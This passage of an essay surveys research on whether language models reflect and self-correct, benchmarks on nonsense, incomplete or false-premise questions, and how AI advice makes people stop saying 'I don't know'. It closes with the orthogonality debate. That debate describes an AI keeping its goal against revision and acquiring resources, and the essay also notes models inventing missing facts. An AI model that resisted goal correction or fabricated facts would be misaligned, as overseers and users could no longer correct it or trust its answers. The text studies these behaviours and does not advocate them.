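In other cases, the word "wait" came from training data. OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, used it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training on general text. After a further stage, whose data included reasoning models' chains of thought, the rate was 4.03. Developers had trained 14 models on such text from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of them began using it.

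The effect of reinforcement learning depended on its details. In OLMo-3 it raised the rate from 4.9 to about 12.4. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" by training it on 512 correct solutions full of the word. After 400 steps of their own version of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in more than 3 million tokens of output. Accuracy meanwhile rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. If writing "wait" had been important for getting the right answers, the training should have preserved it.

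However, the absence of a word like "wait" doesn't prove that a model isn't checking its work. A model can put its solution back into the original equation and confirm that both sides agree without writing that it is checking, or it can use other words. One model in the study rarely wrote "wait" but began many sentences with "but" or "perhaps". Kou and colleagues state that they measured wording, not reflection itself.

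In models that write "wait", the word is some evidence of a preceding error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7 per cent of the flawed cases and 25.4 per cent of the correct ones, up from 47.1 and 19.9 per cent before. The trained model was better at spotting errors but also raised more false alarms. At these rates, if one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13 per cent of its "waits" would follow an error, because correct steps would far outnumber flawed ones.

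### First answers and second thoughts

Checking whether reflection changes the answer measures self-correction more directly. Kang, Deng and colleagues did this in *First Try Matters* (2025) for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five sets of maths problems and used another language model to find every place where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection and checked whether each later answer matched the one before it.

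More than 90 per cent of the models' reflections confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas Dewey thought people reflect when something perplexes them.

These figures understate how useful reflection is. Most first answers were right, so confirming them was correct. Suppose a model first solves 80 of 100 problems, then reflection corrects three of the 20 wrong answers and spoils one of the right ones. Accuracy rises by only two points, yet the model has corrected 15 per cent of its mistakes. Kang and colleagues also left out any checking that came before the first answer. On hard problems the first answer comes late, so a model may have corrected several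 steps by then.

In their training experiment, they cut correct solutions short at different points to make sets of training examples with one to six reflections per solution. Each set had 28 million tokens. Two smaller models trained on six reflections per solution scored 4.05 points higher on average than when trained on one, even though the six-reflection set covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and better corrections for only 0.3.

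Kang and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from seeing several routes to the same answer. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found a similar pattern in people, whose cognitive ability was more closely linked to having a correct first intuition than to correcting a wrong one. In both cases, earlier reflection may reduce the need for it later, though in the models' case another model had done the earlier reflection.

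The quality of the reflection also matters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 categories, mostly with the help of a language model. After giving an answer, models usually rechecked the result without looking for possible causes of error or trying another strategy. When the researchers prompted for these deeper kinds of reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the model got 43 right. Some of these might have succeeded on any second attempt, but the result suggests that models can often reflect better than they do.

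Mathematical problems have definite answers, which makes them unusually easy to check. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis chose a more open-ended task in *Illusions of reflection* (2025). They asked eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions like the one about the bat and the ball. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published question. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts (23 per cent) met these conditions. The researchers then told the models which questions had failed and asked them to explain why and try again, which raised the average success rate to 44 per cent.

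When a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first in 85 per cent of cases. The models could therefore explain a fault in writing and then repeat it. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. The exact figures are uncertain because the language models used as graders agreed only moderately with human graders. The experiment still suggests that self-correction is weaker when no simple test defines success.

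### Corrections that don't appear in the text

A model might also detect an error without writing anything about it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) by inserting arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models. In one problem, the mistake carried through to the end of the chain of thought, which ended with the answer $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

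On simple word problems, the three models from DeepSeek's R1 family gave the right final answer without correcting the mistake in the reasoning in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43 per cent of mistakes in the word problems and 82 per cent in harder problems.

The models might have remembered the answers from training, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. Phan and colleagues tested these explanations by writing new problems and by hiding the question from the model, which still recovered in some cases. They also calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between runs where it had recovered and ordinary runs. Adding this pattern of activity while the models were working made them better at finding errors, and subtracting it made them worse. In the largest model, the words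 most closely associated with the pattern included "Wait", "but" and "however".

So a model can have something like an internal counterpart of "wait" without writing the word, which is the best reason to think it may be checking even when the word is absent. But the models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. In ordinary runs on the word problems, the smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion 17.5 per cent of the time and then gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those cases.

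Trouche and colleagues found that people, too, are better at criticising arguments they believe to be someone else's. In models, the difference may have a simpler cause. An inserted mistake can appear in a problem the model would otherwise solve easily, while its own mistakes tend to come on problems too hard for it. Experiments with inserted mistakes therefore probably overestimate how well models catch their own.

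### Is the written text reasoning?

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought improve results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside the model and that much of it isn't useful. One of the studies behind this view, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps open models wrote for maths problems had little effect on their answers.

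Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, calls a model's chain of thought "mumblings". His laboratory found in 2025 that replacing the correct reasoning in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce its performance on a formal task. Models trained only on correct reasoning also sometimes wrote invalid reasoning before a correct answer. He suspects that models mostly do "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that a chain of thought helps them as muttering to oneself can help a person remember something.

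Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told the magazine about the company's best model. A well-known Apple study found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles got harder. Bubeck dismissed this finding as the result of a training quirk that had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems suggest that the text a model writes while reasoning sometimes contributes to the computation. In a transformer, the written tokens are the only way for a result from the last layer to get back to the first. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can provide, intermediate results have to pass through those tokens. The tokens need not mean to the model what they mean to a human reader, though, and Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees they will be meaningful. Kambhampati's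 experiments show that a readable argument isn't always necessary, but they don't show that it has no effect when a model works through a long and unfamiliar problem.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word "reasoning" on different grounds. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and its training rewards it for matching data, not for following logic. Changing an irrelevant detail may therefore change its answer. Højer attributes the benefit of chains of thought to the extra computing power that Merrill and Sabharwal described. But people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either, as the argument about roses shows. And everything a language model writes can be described as next-token prediction, including text in which it finds a real mistake, so this description can't settle whether a model checks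 its work.

For critical thinking, whether a model removes its errors matters more than whether the text counts as reasoning. A model that removes its errors using unreadable text has still detected them, although people would find it much harder to see how.

### What the strongest models add

Much of the evidence for weak self-correction comes from small open models, because researchers can download them, change their reasoning and measure their internal activity. Zhu and colleagues studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Phan and colleagues studied models with between 4 and 32 billion. The training runs in *Inherited, Not Invented* used models with up to 32 billion parameters and dealt only with mathematics in English. Kang and colleagues included a much larger model, and Weatherhead and colleagues tested the leading models, but the models in both studies dated from 2025 or earlier.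 All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings may not apply to the latest models.

Outside researchers can't simply repeat the experiments on those models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought. The theorems about written steps should still hold, because they apply to transformers of any size. The finding that corrections are rare is less likely to carry over, because it comes from problems with short answers, most of which the models solved at the first attempt. The strongest models now work on tasks in which one uncorrected error can ruin hours of work.

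In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model did this in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine. When the magazine asked whether the model had used anything beyond its chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean, Bubeck answered that people don't use Lean when they reason.

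This is strong evidence that a model can keep a long argument free of fatal errors without an outside checker. Even a small error rate per step would ruin most long arguments if nothing caught the mistakes, so the model must either make very few mistakes or find most of them itself. OpenAI's publication doesn't show which, because it is a rewritten summary of the original chain of thought. Two human experts produced it with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model, and it may leave out the false starts and corrections that would show how the model checked its work.

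The unit-distance proof is also hard to explain as retrieval alone, since nobody had written a solution that the model could have learned. Kambhampati could reply that the model combined familiar steps in a new way. Even then, something had to reject the combinations that didn't work, and no separate program did.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence than the unit-distance proof about how well a model can check itself, because Lean checked the finished argument. In about 17 million lines of code, even one faulty line in a million would have left 17 errors, and Lean would not have certified any result that depended on them. Claude therefore didn't need to be able to find every mistake itself. The finished proof also doesn't show how many drafts Lean rejected, or how many errors Claude and Alpöge had already found. It is still excellent evidence that a mathematician,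 a model and a proof checker can together produce an error-free argument of this length.

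## Whether stronger models question a bad question, 2023 to 2026

A model can get every step right and still give a useless answer if the question makes no sense. BullshitBench, a test from 2026, consists entirely of such questions. One of them treats "fiduciary intensity" as a property of individual paragraphs in a company's board resolution, although no such measure exists. The answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included the caveat that this was "not a standard legal term", but still defined it and built a scoring framework around the definition. Any scores it produced would be meaningless. A critical answer would have explained that directors owe duties to the company and that nobody can measure those duties paragraph by paragraph, then asked what the user wanted to find out.

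### A hundred nonsense questions

Peter Gostev built BullshitBench from 100 questions that combine real technical terms and look legitimate but are incoherent. They cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

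| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

Until late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's models then objected to more than 70 per cent of them, and later to more than 90 per cent. Claude models took the top 11 places in the ranking. OpenAI's score rose from 12 per cent with GPT-4o to 48 per cent with GPT-5.4. Arena describes this as little improvement, which seems harsh for a fourfold rise. Google's scores, which rose from 15 to 48 per cent and then fell to 37 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, are better evidence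 that newer models aren't automatically more critical.

Developers have since released much stronger models. In the experiment with the impossible beam, three recent models rejected 78 of 90 flawed problems, so the lower scores in the table are probably a poor guide to the best models of December 2026. But those were mechanics problems, and a model that spots a physical contradiction may still accept invented jargon.

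Gostev concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that this ability doesn't simply emerge with scale or reasoning. The main evidence is that one company's models improved suddenly while its competitors' equally modern models did not. But he also found that larger models tend to do better, among those whose size is public. Two big exceptions are DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and scored 13 per cent, and Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion and scored 78 per cent. Large models also tend to be newer and to have had more expensive training, so the correlation can't show that size itself made the difference.

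The case for training is circumstantial too, because outsiders can't see what Anthropic changed. The company has published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training other models on Claude's replies doesn't seem to be enough to make them better at questioning bad questions. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique of the benchmark, compared models that had learned from large numbers of these replies, including some DeepSeek models, with models that had not. On a scale from 0 to 2, the first group averaged 0.65 and the second 0.66. Perhaps few of the replies dealt with nonsense.

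### A test of detection or of style?

The critique's main objection is that the benchmark does not distinguish noticing nonsense from refusing to engage with it. Gemini's reply about fiduciary intensity counts as a complete failure, even though it said that the term was not standard. About 6 per cent of the failed replies explicitly flagged the nonsense in this way. Counting them as partial successes would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, which would hardly affect the comparison.

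The strict scoring is also defensible, because if a model describes a medical concept as unusual but then recommends a treatment based on it, the patient may still follow the advice. The score measures reasonably well whether a model protects its user from a bad question, but less reliably whether it detected the problem.

The three judges belong to model families that the test ranks, so they may be biased towards their own families. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models an average of 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. But the Claude judge was slightly stricter than the others towards Anthropic's models, so favouritism doesn't explain Claude's lead. The judges disagreed on 30 per cent of replies, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

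Most surprisingly, extra reasoning lowered the score in several model families. In the critique's 25 comparisons of the same model at different settings, reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On one legal question, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning answered, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from theories of psychology.

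Length explains at most a small part of this effect, although the critique attributes much of it to length. Models other than Claude did tend to write longer replies when they reasoned, and the judges mark a reply down if the answer outweighs the objection. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, which corresponds to only about 14 per cent of the variation. In the Gemini example, the longer reply was also worse for the user because it left out the fact that the quantity was zero, which the shorter reply had included.

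### When information is missing

People rarely ask about fiduciary intensity, but they often leave out information needed to answer their question. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog, saying that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but not mentioning the dog's weight. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150. A good reply asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this abstention, a term they also use for pointing out a false premise or admitting ignorance.

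AbstentionBench tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Among Llama models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how well they abstained, or declined to answer when they should. This is a cleaner comparison than Arena's, because the models had the same developer and similar training. The relation between accuracy and abstention depended on what was wrong with the question. Models that solved more of the valid school maths problems also abstained more often when information was missing, but on questions about events too recent for their training data, the more accurate models abstained less.

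Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in maths and science, where it improved accuracy. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised accuracy further, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. A small language model classified the replies as abstentions or answers and matched human labels 88 per cent of the time, so minor differences may be noise.

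Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, found a similar pattern when they removed one necessary fact from maths problems. A question might ask how many metres James runs in a week without giving the length of his sprints. The table covers 582 elementary problems. It shows how often five models identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing fact, and the average length of their replies in tokens.

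| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Identified the gap | Length, fact missing | Length, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| s1.1-32B, built from the Qwen model | Yes | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |

The two models based on Qwen give the most direct comparison. The one trained for reasoning wrote more than twenty times as much about incomplete problems as the other, but identified about a third as many of them as incomplete. However, o1 did better than any of the ordinary models, so a model can learn to reason at length without losing the ability to object to a flawed question.

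The problem's difficulty also mattered. When Fan and colleagues removed a fact from competition problems, GPT-4o identified only 15.4 per cent of the gaps and o1 identified 30.8 per cent. Recognising that a hard problem is missing a fact can require much of the mathematics needed to solve it.

The simplest incomplete question in the study was "What is the value of a?", with no other information. DeepSeek-R1 thought about it for several minutes, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar waste on 150 trick prompts that people find easy. The reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as much as necessary and often failed where GPT-4o succeeded.

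These models often have the skill to see the problem but not the disposition to act on it. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models frequently noticed the missing fact early, then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and carried on. Kirichenko and colleagues also found expressions of doubt in chains of thought that ended with a definite answer. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. A prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more false alarms. Similarly, o4-mini did better on the planted contradictions once it was told what to look for.

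### When the question contains a false belief

Reasoning gives better results when the user believes something false that the model could check from memory. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests that assumed it was true to different degrees. For the claim that garlic cures colds, the mildest request would ask whether it does, and the strongest would demand an article with citations showing that it does.

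Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 per cent when the request was most insistent. A good critical thinker would give little weight to how strongly the user words a request, because strong wording is not evidence.

Some of the improvement came from models disagreeing more readily. Reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent. Reasoning models also took a side more often when the evidence was mixed. One version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS correctly stayed neutral on 25.7 per cent of such claims with reasoning off, but on only 7.9 per cent with reasoning at the medium setting.

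Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model expressed doubt in its chain of thought. In most of these cases, it then made a small factual error while gathering support for the claim, and built on that error. In 43 per cent of the failures, the model selected or misrepresented evidence to suit the claim. Perkins found a similar pattern in people, whose extra arguments mostly supported their own position, though the models were defending the user's.

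These results conflict less with the missing-fact experiments than they seem to. A model that thinks longer about garlic and colds may recall evidence against the claim. Thinking longer about James's sprints cannot reveal how long they are, but it gives the model more chances to invent a length. The studies also used different models, and Sathyanathan and colleagues tested theirs in December 2025, so part of the difference may come from better training.

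### What happens when only answers earn rewards

Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from admitting doubt. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Even at longer odds, guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the average score for answering is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of being right, so a model should answer only when *p* is above 50 per cent.

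Penalizing wrong answers isn't enough to teach a model to doubt questions, though. If every training problem has an answer, the model never sees one it should reject. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models invent missing facts because of both the rewards and the steady supply of well-formed problems. In their preliminary tests, models often wrote something like "we need to know" and then "let us assume", and nearly half of the reply could come after the first sign of doubt.

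Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation in Tülu 3, a set of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example replies and from people's preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply when the models learned from example replies. The researchers suspect that few of those examples involved such questions.

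Qiu and colleagues changed both the training problems and the rewards. Half of the problems were complete, and the other half were missing a sentence that contained a necessary number.

1. The model either tries to solve the problem or says that information is missing.
2. If it tries to solve the problem, it gets negative feedback and no reward, and may try again.
3. If it says that information is missing, it gets a detection reward, and the training program supplies the missing sentence. Each earlier turn halves this reward.
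4. The model then gets a larger reward if it solves the completed problem.

If the basic rewards are 1 point each, a model that asks at once and then solves the problem earns 0.3 for asking and 0.7 for the solution. A model that first attempts an answer and asks on its second turn earns 0.15 for asking and the same 0.7 for the solution. On a complete problem, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer but loses 2 for an unnecessary question, so it can't succeed by questioning every problem.

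The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially detected 4.6 per cent of incomplete problems. A prompt warning that information might be missing raised this to 45.7 per cent, learning from example replies raised it to 64.6, and the new rewards raised it to 90.8. Performance on complete problems did not fall, and on one standard test it improved by up to 7 per cent.

This is much stronger evidence than the BullshitBench rankings that developers can train models to check premises, because the researchers controlled the training and compared the same model before and after. The improvement from the prompt alone suggests that much of the original failure was due to the models' disposition. However, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the missing facts were all sentences with numbers, a narrow kind of flaw. Qiu and colleagues report that the behaviour carried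 over to other tasks, but a missing number is much easier to define than a false assumption in a business plan.

### Doubt in scientific work

Researchers need to doubt ideas that look reasonable, including their own. Bao, Wu and colleagues examined how often language models do this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' hypotheses. They then invited the authors to rate the models' hypotheses for their own papers, and 6,749 took part.

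Bao and colleagues looked for hypotheses that predict no effect where one might expect an effect, for example that a popular teaching method makes no difference to grades. Human authors had proposed such a null hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Journals prefer positive findings, so models may have learned from a literature in which null results are scarce. Sycophancy is another possible cause, but models not yet trained to follow instructions and please users did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

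The missing hypotheses are a small part of what scientists do, since the human rate is only 0.8 per cent. The models' performance as judges may matter more. Scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on novelty, feasibility or probability. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than human ones. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, gave them an average of 7.30 out of 9, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own. The experts' ratings did not support this preference.

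Training helped here too. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated differently. It predicted the scientists' preferences up to 27 per cent better than the leading judge models, and agreed with them more reliably than reviewers agree with each other. But these preferences are an imperfect standard. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so a model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn this caution.

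The judges in this survey included Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a tool based on o4-mini, all from 2025. Later models do much better at some kinds of research judgement. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Each model received summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder and wrote 15 proposals. Doctoral students and language models then made blind comparisons between the proposals and shortened versions of Snyder's papers.

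GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's in only 9 per cent of comparisons. They tended to use crude methods, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with those that had not, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 produced designs that beat Snyder's in more than half of comparisons. Their designs used natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create comparable groups.

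The newest models still mostly failed to propose questions more valuable than Snyder's. They were better at finding a way to answer a question than at choosing one, which looks like the gap between instrumental intelligence and judging which goals are worth pursuing. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers doubt whether question quality in political science is a clear enough target for AI. The result shows that graders preferred Snyder's questions, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack a well-defined ability.

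Judgement seems to be improving very fast in AI research, where experiments give quicker and clearer feedback. Hall and Myers cite an October 2026 analysis by the organisation P-Zero, which found that models' ability to direct their own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts. Doubling at that rate gives roughly a tenfold increase in ten months.

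### Leaving the doubt to the user

An uncritical model might still be useful if its users do the questioning. This works only if people keep their own standards for what they know when an AI offers them an answer, and Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that many do not.

The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Relying on a good adviser is sensible, so an experiment with good advice couldn't have shown whether people were deferring too much.

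In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. The second experiment used wrong answers prepared in advance, so that technical failures couldn't affect the result, and the rates were 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it. In the third, people with access to AI were right less often than those without it (10 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent), but their average confidence was higher (75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6).

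Some groups in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The payments made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, but most of their answers with AI available still lost them money, so someone who declined every question would have done better.

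The effect did not depend on people choosing to ask for help. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without payments, the share of declined answers fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

These experiments exaggerate how much harm AI advice usually does, because real advice is right much more often. The stronger models the researchers checked, including GPT-5.5, answered most of the film questions correctly. Participants may have trusted the advice because AI had been useful to them before, and few people have much at stake in a film quiz. An engineer checking a calculation in her own field has more relevant knowledge and more reason to question an answer.

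Even so, these participants stopped doubting when they didn't know the answer themselves, which is when people most need to doubt. Reminders about the cost of mistakes helped little. In the fourth experiment, people with access to AI saw the payment rules before every question, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose only from 2 to 8 per cent. People without AI who saw the same reminders declined 41 per cent.

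## Whether a dangerous AI must be able to question its goals

An AI that acts by itself could do serious damage if it pursued a harmful goal. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nobody should count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to recognise such a goal as harmful and give it up. He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips, or counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

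### Why intelligence might not improve goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Legg and Hutter's formula measures much the same thing. This definition makes the thesis plausible, because the skills that help a factory manager make more paperclips would also help her make more vaccines. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complex goal.

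The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that planning skill matters more than this kind of rationality for predicting what a powerful system will do.

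A strange but otherwise harmless goal can become dangerous through what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it survives, keeps that goal and acquires resources. Even a modest goal can give an AI reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can inspect them again in case it made a mistake, then build better instruments and repeat the inspection. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI has no other use for its resources, it never has a reason to stop. It doubts its own work more than any human would without ever questioning whether the paperclips are worth the effort.

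### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk (here, human extinction) as two premises and a conclusion. They object that the meaning of "intelligence" changes halfway through the argument.

1. Developers may realistically build superintelligent AI, and people would not be able to control it.
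2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but with "intelligence" meaning something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, since people would lose control of a system that greatly outdid them at nearly everything. The second concerns instrumental intelligence. Combining them is a mistake because the word changes meaning, as "bank" does between "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks."

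The argument might still work if instrumental intelligence were enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt this, because a program that considers only chess moves can't threaten humanity. It becomes dangerous only if it looks beyond the board and realises, say, that more computing power would help it win. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why an AI with the general's breadth of view would never consider whether its final goal is worth pursuing. A Go program that can work out that being turned off would stop it from winning should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

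The comparison supports them less than it seems to. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes a step towards her goal but keeps the goal. Bostrom also expects intelligent agents to revise their steps routinely.

If the second premise is about general intelligence instead, its defenders have to explain why such an agent wouldn't reason its way out of a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon see four possible answers. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but never inclined to. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

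### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes through the same four answers and also rejects two of them.

1. *The agent cannot reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligent system can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
2. *It could reflect but would not.* The agent would certainly assess its instrumental goals, which are steps towards the final one. It would probably examine its final goal at times too, but how often is an open question that may depend on its design.
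3. *It would reflect but never revise its final goal.* Häggström defends this answer, with some exceptions.
4. *It would revise its goal but not act on the new one.* He rejects this because an AI's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

His defence of the third answer depends on which standard an agent would use to compare two goals. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. If keeping the goal leads to a billion paperclips and switching leads to a thousand, it keeps the goal. People can reason the same way about what they care about most. A mother offered a pill that would make her stop loving her children would refuse it, even if she knew she would feel perfectly content afterwards.

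Occasionally the same reasoning favours changing a goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Accepting produces more paperclips than refusing, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

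An agent could understand ethics perfectly and still not act on it. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being moved by it. His Go-playing AI could correctly conclude that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and respond "so what", because it cares only about winning at Go. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to mean that the AI cannot have moral thoughts, but Bostrom's wording implies only that such thoughts need not change what the AI wants.

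### Could an agent discover a better goal?

Häggström's mechanism assumes that an agent can judge a new goal only by its present goals. Objective moral truths might provide another standard. For that, he says, moral facts would have to exist that don't depend on anyone's goals, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

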